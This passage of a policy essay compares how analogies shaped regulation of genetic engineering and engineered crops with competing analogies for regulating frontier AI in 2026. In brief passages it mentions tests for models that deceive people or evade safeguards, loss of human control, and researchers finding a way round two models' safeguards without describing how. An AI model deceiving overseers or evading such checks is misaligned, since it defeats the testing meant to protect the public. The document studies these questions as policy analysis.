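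The meeting did not address weapons either. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month later, on 26 March 1975, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, treat the two as separate events, one organised by scientists and the other by states. Matthew Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological warfare, did not attend, and *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* finds no sign in the archives that anyone invited him. Leaving out weapons mattered because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering, and laboratory containment could not stop a government from deliberately making a germ more dangerous.

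The conference spent little time on who should decide, or on whether people ought to alter living things at all. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. A panel of lawyers warned the scientists that the public would insist on a say. The following year, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

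### Testing the feared hazard

The policy depended on the assumption that an engineered bacterium, like a disease germ, could live and spread outside the laboratory. Scientists could test this, and some had already begun. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the discussion moved too fast for anyone to weigh it properly. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen, because after fifty years in laboratories the strain had lost too many of the traits a germ needs.

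NIH also ran an experiment close to the one Berg had postponed. Its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. In the first results, published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA infected no mice with polyoma, although the virus itself infects them very easily. By then biologists also knew that most animal genes contain stretches that the cell has to cut out before it can make a protein, and that bacteria cannot cut them out. Many of the foreign genes that people had worried about would therefore do nothing in a bacterium.

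NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and exempted the experiments it considered safest. It then revised them about every three months, each time publishing the proposal, taking comments and voting in public. By 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and lowered the containment required for most of the rest. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

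Some of this was political, since scientists wanted to head off legislation. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that the risk meetings narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which was the easiest hazard to dismiss. Her criticism is fair where people stretched the Falmouth conclusion too far, since it did not cover other bacteria or organisms designed to survive. But it doesn't undermine the conclusion about K-12 itself, which later experience has supported.

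The first comparison was wrong about the danger but did limited damage. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strict rules that replaced it lasted almost four years. The Asilomar participants had not specified what result would lead them to relax the rules, but they had called for research on whether engineered bacteria could survive outside the laboratory and said that the standards should be strictest at the start. The 1976 swine flu programme had no such arrangement.

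### Invading species or bred crops

The 1976 guidelines had prohibited releasing engineered organisms into the environment. By the early 1980s scientists were asking to release microbes that would protect crops or break down pollution. The evidence on K-12 was of little use in judging these requests, because K-12 was safe only if it couldn't live outdoors, and a useful soil bacterium has to survive there long enough to have an effect.

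Frances Sharples, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a different analogy in a 1982 study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), comparing engineered organisms with species that people had moved to new places. Americans knew some alarming examples. *Biotechnology Released From the Lab* (McChesney and Adler, 1983) mentions starlings, gypsy moths, chestnut blight and kudzu, a vine that people planted to stop erosion but that overran parts of the South. An EPA official said at the time that the agency had "no clue" whether engineered microbes might do anything similar.

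Winston Brill set out the opposing view in *Science* in 1985, comparing engineered organisms with the products of plant breeding. Breeders had crossed crops for generations, shuffling thousands of genes at a time with little idea of which ones, and had not created monstrous weeds. A plant needs many traits to be a successful weed, so adding one or two well-understood genes to maize should not produce one. Farmers had also been adding bacteria to soil for decades to help beans and clover grow. Brill was a respected microbiologist and vice-president for research at Agracetus, which planted 200 engineered tobacco seedlings in Wisconsin in May 1986. According to Hoffmann's *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (1989), this was the first authorised release of an engineered organism.

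Hoffmann also observes that people who wanted stricter rules tended to call biotechnology new, while those who wanted fewer rules tended to say it was not. People also chose analogies that fit the rules they wanted. The ecologists had an interest too, since their comparison implied that regulators should consult them. But each comparison included claims that people could check, and the argument that followed was better than most in this history.

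### Why the comparison could err in both directions

Philip Regal, an ecologist at the University of Minnesota, helped to develop the comparison with introduced species and later wrote its most careful defence, *The true meaning of 'exotic species' as a model* (Regal 1993). In that paper, he complained that biotechnology's supporters had caricatured the comparison as a claim that every engineered organism would be another kudzu. Most introduced species die out, so Regal expected the great majority of engineered organisms to fail in the wild. Judging from the same record, he expected about 90% of those that did establish themselves to be harmless. He thought most of the rest would cause subtle problems but a small number might cause enormous ones, so he argued that regulators should look at each case.

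This also explains why a good record in early trials proved little. Suppose that one kind of engineered organism in a thousand would cause serious harm (the figure is invented). Three hundred releases, each of a different kind, would still have a 74% chance of including none of the harmful ones. The actual trials were even less informative. By 1993 there had been several hundred, but most were small plots of domesticated plants with traits that would not help them in the wild. Companies had also designed them to answer commercial questions.

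The crop comparison was sound for maize, in Regal's view. Breeders have left maize with large, soft seeds that stay on the cob, so it cannot spread without farmers. But people also farm grasses, trees and fish that do perfectly well on their own. Regal therefore thought that the comparison with introduced species could be too pessimistic for some organisms and too optimistic for others:

| Engineered organism | Error from comparing it with an introduced species | Reason |
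|---|---|---|
| Maize with a gene for human insulin | Overstates the risk | The plant cannot survive without farmers, and insulin would not help it |
| A native fish that can tolerate water low in oxygen | Understates the chance of harm | The fish is already adapted to the local climate, diseases and predators |
| A highly competitive bacterium that gives off methane | Understates the possible scale of harm | No introduced species has changed the atmosphere |

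The main technical dispute was about the number of new genes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), a report for Congress, contrasted the one to ten new genes in an engineered organism with the thousands that a foreign species brings. Regal answered that the effect of the new trait is what matters, and that one gene might be enough to free an organism from whatever was keeping its numbers down. Carp, for example, may have become a problem in American waters largely because they tolerate low oxygen. But ecologists disagreed about the causes of even well-known invasions. Some thought that African tilapia had taken over parts of Florida because they could tolerate warm, stagnant water, while others thought it was because they breed all year round.

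Regal's objection refutes the claim that a few genes can never matter, but it doesn't show how often they do, which nobody knew in 1993. The comparison was weakest for harmless microbes, which had rarely caused trouble when they moved between continents. Perhaps communities of microbes resist newcomers, or perhaps, as Regal suggested, the wind had already carried natural microbes everywhere, so no one had ever seen a truly foreign one arrive.

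### The ice-minus bacterium

The dispute reached the courts over the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*. It lives on leaves and makes a protein that starts ice crystals, so plants suffer frost damage at temperatures they might otherwise survive. Steven Lindow and a colleague at the University of California deleted the gene for the protein. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants to replace the natural ones. NIH approved the trial in 1983.

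Neither comparison fitted very well. The bacterium was native and had lost a gene instead of gaining one, and similar mutants already occurred in nature. But it was meant to displace its relatives, which is what makes some introduced species harmful. Critics also asked whether rainfall might change if fewer ice-forming bacteria drifted up into clouds. Lindow said it was "hard to tell for sure", according to McChesney and Adler.

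The Foundation on Economic Trends, the activist Jeremy Rifkin's campaign group, sued, and Judge John Sirica halted the experiment on 16 May 1984 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*). *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Pendorf, 1985) describes the dismay at NIH and among scientists, and quotes Florida's agriculture commissioner, who called the opponents "Luddites". The legal question was whether NIH had studied the environmental effects as federal law required, not whether the bacterium was dangerous. In February 1985 an appeals court agreed that NIH had not adequately studied the effects of this experiment, but lifted Sirica's ban on NIH approving others.

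The case showed the limits of comparing engineered organisms to germs. NIH had set up its committee to judge whether microbes might infect people in laboratories, but was now using it to judge what they might do in a field. In 1983 NIH had also created an easier route to approval for certain engineered plants, provided they were cultivated crops from a genus with no noxious weeds. That rule relied on the comparison with familiar crops, which was still in dispute.

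The outdoor trials finally took place in California in April 1987. Vandals pulled up some of the plants. Monitoring found little spread beyond the plots, and the bacteria reduced frost damage, but the engineered strain never became a commercial product.

### The Coordinated Framework and the ecologists' answer

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility among existing agencies under existing laws. EPA would treat engineered microbes as pesticides or chemicals, the Department of Agriculture would look for plant pests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food and drugs. This approach was quick because it needed no new legislation, but the old laws did not always fit engineered organisms. *Regulating Science* (Fogleman 1987) notes that the toxic substances law might not cover living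 things and that the plant pest law applied only to organisms that harmed plants.

The framework assumed that an organism needed no detailed review if it was not a pathogen and its new genes came from the same genus. Fogleman considered this its most serious fault. The assumption might well be correct, but ecologists did not yet have the data to support it. It also relied on taxonomy, even though two species in the same genus can differ in the trait that keeps one of them rare.

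The Ecological Society of America published its own advice in *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, in which Tiedje, Colwell and colleagues (1989) accepted much of what industry wanted. They supported releases, recommended judging organisms by their traits instead of the technique that produced them, and proposed criteria for giving low-risk cases less scrutiny. But they would not exempt any organism or trait completely. They warned that treating native organisms as safe and foreign ones as risky could fail, because a native organism that can live in a new habitat or season is in effect an introduced one. They also disputed the idea that weak organisms simply disappear, because one with a slight handicap may last for many generations, and natural selection will tend to reduce the handicap.

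By then both sides agreed that an organism's traits mattered more than the technique used to produce them, but they disagreed about what to do when nobody knew what effect a trait would have outdoors. Those who compared engineered organisms to crops would have allowed the release, while those who compared them to invading species would have asked for a study first.

### Substantial equivalence

Once engineered crops were nearly ready for sale, regulators had to decide how to test them as food. The two obvious comparisons were with a new chemical, such as a food additive, which companies must feed to animals at high doses, and with the ordinary version of the same crop. International experts recommended the second comparison in 1990, at a meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development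 (OECD) named this approach "substantial equivalence". The phrase came from American rules that let a company sell a new medical device after showing that it resembles one already on the market.

In practice, a company compares the engineered plant with a conventional one, measuring nutrients, known toxins and other important components. If the two plants match apart from the intended change, regulators focus on that change, usually a new protein, and ask whether it is toxic or likely to cause allergies. The FDA had adopted much the same reasoning in May 1992. It presumed that most foods from engineered plants were as safe as other foods, and asked companies to consult it voluntarily.

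Three British critics, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer, attacked the concept in "Beyond 'substantial equivalence'", published in *Nature* in October 1999. They argued that nobody had defined how similar two foods had to be to count as equivalent, and that chemical similarity was poor evidence of safety because scientists could not yet predict a food's biological effects from its composition. They called the concept pseudo-scientific, a commercial and political judgement presented as science, and said its purpose was to excuse companies from biological and toxicological tests. They estimated that full testing would have delayed each product by at least five years and added about $25 million to its cost.

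Treating engineered food like an additive would also have kept it out of staple foods. Regulators usually set the limit for an additive at a hundredth of the largest dose that doesn't harm animals. If rats stayed healthy on a diet that was half soya, people would be allowed a diet containing only 0.5% soya. Millstone and colleagues saw this as a reason industry had avoided the method. It is equally a reason to think the method doesn't suit whole foods, since ordinary soya would fail too.

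Their best example concerned soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The company had based its original comparison on unsprayed beans, although farmers would spray theirs. In Hesse's terms, an untested feature had been treated as a known similarity, as it had with the anthrax powder in 2001. Monsanto scientists published an analysis of sprayed beans later in 1999 and found their composition comparable to that of ordinary ones. That result was reassuring, but the criticism of the original method was still correct.

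Peter Kearns of the OECD and the Canadian regulator Paul Mayers replied in *Nature* that substantial equivalence had only ever been a way to organise a safety assessment, not a substitute for one. Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver, both plant scientists, asked why critics did not demand the same tests of conventional crops. Their question was reasonable, since ordinary breeding had produced the Lenape potato, which American growers had to withdraw in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

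The comparison with familiar food did help catch one hazard. In the early 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a protein from Brazil nuts to soybeans to make better animal feed. Because the gene came from a food that causes allergies, the company had the beans tested. Blood serum from eight of nine people with Brazil nut allergy reacted to the protein, and Pioneer abandoned the product. An allergen from a source that people had never eaten would be harder to spot. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, accepted part of the critics' case in guidelines that describe substantial equivalence as a starting point and not a safety assessment in itself.

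### How the judgements turned out

The comparison with familiar food has held up well on health. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies, found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were riskier than other foods. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them, and found no pattern suggesting harm. Such a comparison could reveal a large effect but would probably miss a small one. Feeding trials can help detect smaller effects. In a two-year study funded by the European Union and published in 2019, rats that ate glyphosate-tolerant maize showed no adverse effects. These findings do not show that a future crop with a very different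 trait would be safe.

The ecologists were right that engineered genes would spread. For *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S.*, Schafer and colleagues (2011) searched roadsides in North Dakota and found canola at 288 of 631 sites. At 80% of those sites, the plants they tested carried an engineered gene for herbicide tolerance. Two plants each carried genes for tolerance to two herbicides. No company sold that combination, so it had presumably arisen by crossing.

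Creeping bentgrass, which companies engineered for golf courses, came closer to what Regal had feared, because it is a hardy perennial with wild relatives. Watrud and colleagues (2004) found that pollen from test fields in Oregon had fertilised plants up to 21 km away. The grass escaped, and efforts to eradicate it failed. It is a nuisance in irrigation ditches, where glyphosate no longer kills it. Still, the 2016 committee knew of no case in which genes moving from an engineered crop into a wild relative had harmed the environment. Herbicide tolerance gives a plant no advantage where nobody sprays, so these cases are weak evidence about traits such as drought resistance.

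The most expensive problem was weeds that evolved resistance to weedkiller, which neither comparison had emphasised. Farmers began planting glyphosate-tolerant soybeans in 1996, and many of them stopped using other weedkillers. In 2000, horseweed survived glyphosate on a Delaware farm that had relied on it for only three years. Dozens of weed species have since evolved resistance somewhere in the world. They became resistant because spraying the same chemical over huge areas killed the susceptible plants and left the resistant ones to breed, not because they got resistance from the crops.

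A better analogy was available in weeds, which had been evolving resistance to herbicides other than glyphosate since about 1970. In 1997, Monsanto scientists argued in *Weed Technology* that resistance to glyphosate was unlikely to become common, partly because weeds had shown so little of it in two decades of use. But ryegrass in Australia had already become resistant, and those two decades involved much lighter use because farmers had not been able to spray glyphosate over a growing crop. The EPA did plan for resistance in insects. It required farmers who grew insect-killing crops to plant some ordinary ones nearby, so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with resistant ones. This has delayed resistance in several pests, though not in all.

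### Why American and European rules diverged

The European Community adopted two directives in 1990, one on contained use and one on deliberate release. Fredrickson explains that they were meant to harmonise the member states' rules. They applied to any organism produced by genetic modification, whereas the American framework sorted products by their intended use. The two approaches did not differ very much at first. European governments had helped to write the OECD report, and a European law of 1997 let companies sell some engineered foods after only notifying the authorities that the foods were substantially equivalent to existing ones.

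European policy then changed sharply. The EU approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004. A 2003 law abolished the shortcut for substantially equivalent foods, required a safety assessment for each product and extended labelling. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt in approvals, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it had caused undue delay. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe. The EU still imports large amounts of engineered soya for animal feed.

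Trust explains this split better than different analogies do, because officials on both sides of the Atlantic had accepted the same analogy and had much the same evidence. Engineered soya from America first reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that BSE had probably infected people. Ministers had spent years saying that beef was safe because it resembled something people had always eaten, and the argument for engineered food sounded similar. Supermarkets removed the products when shoppers objected, and European farmers had less to gain from them than American growers of maize and soya.

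Gene editing, which can make small changes without adding foreign DNA, has since revived the comparison with bred crops in Europe. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited organisms fell under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to treat edited plants much like conventional ones if the same changes could have come from ordinary breeding. They excluded plants edited to tolerate herbicides.

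## The analogies in use for AI and the policies they bring

The analogies for AI are all in use at once, whereas those for genetic engineering came one after another. Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each published a plan for regulation based on a different analogy. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose aviation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI the international nuclear inspectorate. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and they disagreed mainly about who should have the final say.

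Most analogies for AI don't imply any particular regulator. Maas's review, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 of them under five headings: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. They include an alien, a slave, a judge, an "intelligence forklift" and a toxin. Someone who calls a chatbot a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings likely words together without understanding them, is saying how far to trust it but not who should inspect it. The review's summary table, from 2023, includes nuclear weapons and electricity but not medicines, aircraft or stockbroking.

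### Nuclear weapons and materials

Researchers have studied the nuclear comparison more than any other. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four problem areas, and the lessons differ so much from one area to the next that "the nuclear analogy" is several analogies.

One group of works covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at international control. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that they had limited success at best. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the expectation of a secure lead near the end, because rivals will be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe draw the more hopeful lesson that a shock can make radical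 proposals respectable for a while, as it did between 1944 and 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the technology.

Work on international security borrows from deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state would hold back from using superintelligent AI to dominate others because it would expect them to attack the infrastructure the AI depended on. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under the proposal, member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Stafford and colleagues' model combines an arms race with a patent race. In it, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems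 sooner.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model in writing on international institutions for AI. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed something like it for superintelligence in 2023. Altman's 2026 version, as Axios describes it, is a forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. The IAEA does not certify companies or control access to markets, so "an IAEA for AI" can describe quite different policies. Hatz found that most studies of the idea stress its limits, and that many recommend combining parts of several existing bodies.

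Sastry and colleagues give the main reason for treating chips like uranium. Chips are physical objects with few suppliers, so they are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms treaties, thinks verification could be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrate on hardware.

Hatz's remaining group draws more on nuclear power stations than on weapons, and concerns domestic regulation. Gabriel Weil and others have written about AI liability in general. Trout draws on nuclear liability, examining laws that make a plant's operator liable, cap that liability and require insurance. Ortega looks at how the nuclear industry reports accidents and near-misses, and suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events they will have to report.

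Governments could also copy the Manhattan Project itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop AI with human-level abilities. Unlike the other uses of nuclear history, this one is an argument for building the technology faster.

Hatz thinks comparing AI to nuclear technology is useful even though the two differ a good deal, because the comparison provides concepts and warnings and widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. The differences can also be informative. For example, researchers who concluded that IAEA-style inspection would not work on software turned to chips instead.

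An international monopoly over advanced chips may sound less outlandish to people who know that the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed one over dangerous nuclear activities. But the plan failed, so the precedent widens the discussion without making such a monopoly more likely to succeed.

### Medicines and aircraft

The comparison with medicines leads to proposals for approval before sale. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, supported the idea on a podcast on 6 October 2026. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) describes Hinton's proposal as an FDA-style approval system. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a company cannot just invent a drug and sell it, but must first convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars,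 and that AI companies should face at least that requirement.

Hinton had apparently picked up the comparison with drugs shortly before. Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), reports that it came up at a private briefing for US senators he had just attended, and that he agreed with it. He wanted to use it to change the burden of proof. Companies now release a model and deal with problems as they appear. Under his proposal, they would first have to show that the model was safe, and someone independent would judge the evidence.

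Hinton uses a different analogy when he calls for a ban on releasing large models openly, which lets anyone download and modify them. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that he compared such releases to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. The two comparisons are compatible, since a regulator could license some products and forbid others, but they would lead to very different rules for the same open model.

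In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called "cars, airplanes, or drugs" the best analogy for AI at its current stage. These are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those dangers.

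Although Amodei lists drugs among his analogies, he does not want AI companies to go through anything like the FDA's procedure. He also complains in the essay that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and asks for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover.

Amodei also expects his analogy to stop fitting. The most powerful systems may come to look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials", and would then need stricter controls. This is close to a revision trigger, but he does not name the observation that would set it off. He already uses the nuclear comparison in foreign policy. He writes that AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

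### A regulator for stockbrokers

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI "much like" the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine them. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

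The new body would choose benchmarks and call any model that scored above certain thresholds a "frontier" model, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. It would work with government laboratories on national security matters. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Smaller developers whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt.

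Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests perhaps every three months, and eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the work needs expensive computers and highly paid experts. Independent specialists and people from the open-source community would sit on the board. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, which goes well beyond anything FINRA does for brokers.

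*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists a wide range of supporters. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump who had generally opposed AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC.

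Bessent is a former hedge fund manager, so a financial regulator would have been a familiar precedent. A simpler explanation is that the SEC, as Kahn notes, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them. This made the template available, and it also suited an administration that did not want to be seen licensing AI.

Critics pointed to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA had labelled no brokerages high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a definite timetable for making the rules compulsory.

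The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* offers a rival analogy for one part of the plan. It sees industry funding as most like companies paying agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that badly damaged trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper does not reject a FINRA-style body. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would have only neutral money fund decisions about what counts as safe.

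### Dangerous pathogens and Asilomar

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels" for its models and described the levels as loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. As a model becomes more dangerous, the company has to meet stricter standards for security and deployment. Other developers adopted policies with their own thresholds, but that alone does not show that they drew on the biosafety analogy.

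Anthropic has since found a weakness in fixed lists of precautions. Amodei warns that 95% of the compliance effort can go to requirements that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. He writes that this has happened several times with the company's voluntary policies. A company can rewrite such a policy fairly easily, but a law is much harder to change.

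AI researchers have used the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a model for their own meetings. A panel met at Asilomar in 2009 to discuss the long-term future of AI, and chose the site because of the 1975 conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, held a larger meeting there that produced 23 voluntary "Asilomar AI Principles". NIH had made the recommendations on DNA a condition of its grants, but no research funder did the same with the AI principles. In 2023 the institute asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Its letter cited other technologies that society had paused, including human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

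### Consumer products

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of an analogy that became law. Hatz traces its risk management approach to product safety law, and the Act refers to the EU's "New Legislative Framework", the common rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must check that the system meets the requirements, keep technical records, attach a CE mark and monitor the system after sale.

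For some systems this is hardly an analogy, because AI that controls a lift or forms part of a medical device belongs to a product that European law already covered. The comparison matters more for software that screens job applicants, which the Act also treats as high-risk. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

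### Electricity and "normal technology"

People who compare AI with electricity usually mean that its effects will be large and reach the whole economy. Hassabis says that AI with all the abilities of the human brain would be closer to electricity or fire than to the internet, but his proposals for controlling it come from finance. The comparison shows how important he thinks AI is but doesn't affect his regulatory plan.

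In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology, a category in which they include even electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI at a similarly gradual pace, which would give institutions time to adjust. They therefore recommend making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, and oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and fail badly once someone got round them.

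Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that policymakers should use several comparisons together. The comparison with nuclear technology suggests audits, tracking of computing power and export controls. The Industrial Revolution suggests retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. The history of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones suggests that a few companies will dominate production while open-source groups act as a counterweight. Using all three makes a government less likely to overlook a whole class of problem. But it gives no way to choose between them when they conflict, as they do over whether companies should be allowed to release powerful models openly.

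The table sets out the main comparisons. Advocates rarely state the key likeness, so the second column gives the one that each policy needs.

| Source case | Key likeness | Control | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors can check what states and companies are doing | International agency | Altman |
| Uranium | Nobody can do without a physical input that few suppliers make | Limits on chips | O'Keefe; Sastry and colleagues; Amodei |
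| Mutual assured destruction | Each rival can destroy what the other depends on | Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Manhattan Project | Concentrated public money and talent speed up a breakthrough | State-led project | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Medicines | Tests before sale can reveal serious harm | Developer proves safety first | Tutt; Hinton |
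| Aircraft | Tests can find dangerous designs before use | Outside testing, with a government power to block release | Amodei |
| Stockbroking | Industry has money and expertise that government lacks, and supervision keeps it honest | Industry-funded standards body | Hassabis |
| Pathogens | People can grade the hazard before exposure | Safety levels | Anthropic |
| Consumer products | Makers can check a system against set standards | Conformity assessment and CE mark | European Union |
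| Electricity | Adoption is slow enough for institutions to adapt | Resilience, with few limits on development | Narayanan and Kapoor |

### What governments had done by December 2026

A policy can resemble an older one without anyone having copied it, so the best evidence that a government has used an analogy is a document that names the source case. Several AI policy documents do this. The AI Act names the EU's product rules. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares competition over AI with the space race. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives researchers access to federal data and supercomputers for AI-driven science. His order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Both American documents use their comparisons to argue for speed.

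The chip controls are a less certain case. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The works that Hatz cites for treating chips like uranium date from 2023 to 2025, so they cannot have prompted the first rules. The government justified those rules by citing the chips' military uses, including the design of weapons of mass destruction, and that justification does not depend on chips resembling uranium.

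In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios reported that the administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", so the medicines analogy seems to have influenced it mainly as an example of what to avoid. In July 2026 Hassabis published his own plan for a voluntary 30-day review. The 30-day figure was already in the order, though a reader of his essay alone might assume it came from FINRA.

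The government acted much more forcefully the same month. On 12 June the commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that security researchers at Amazon had found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent about it a day earlier. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

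The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This existing law gave officials a policy template they could use quickly. Applying it here depends on a disputed comparison between handing technology to a foreigner and letting one type questions into a model. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves its American servers in the second case. An Anthropic customer sued over the directive on 23 June.

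Lawfare's article calls the combined result a licensing system in practice. Officials got there by responding to a security scare with the powers they had, not by deciding that AI was like a drug or an aircraft.

The next step did not follow FINRA closely either. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "What's In A Name?", by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hassabis had wanted one body to test every company's frontier models, but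 under this arrangement the companies hire the auditors.

The terms "internal controls" and "external auditor" come from company accounting, but they are weak evidence that the accord was modelled on finance, because outside auditors also inspect factories, food suppliers and airlines. They would be good evidence only if the accord or its drafters named finance as the precedent.

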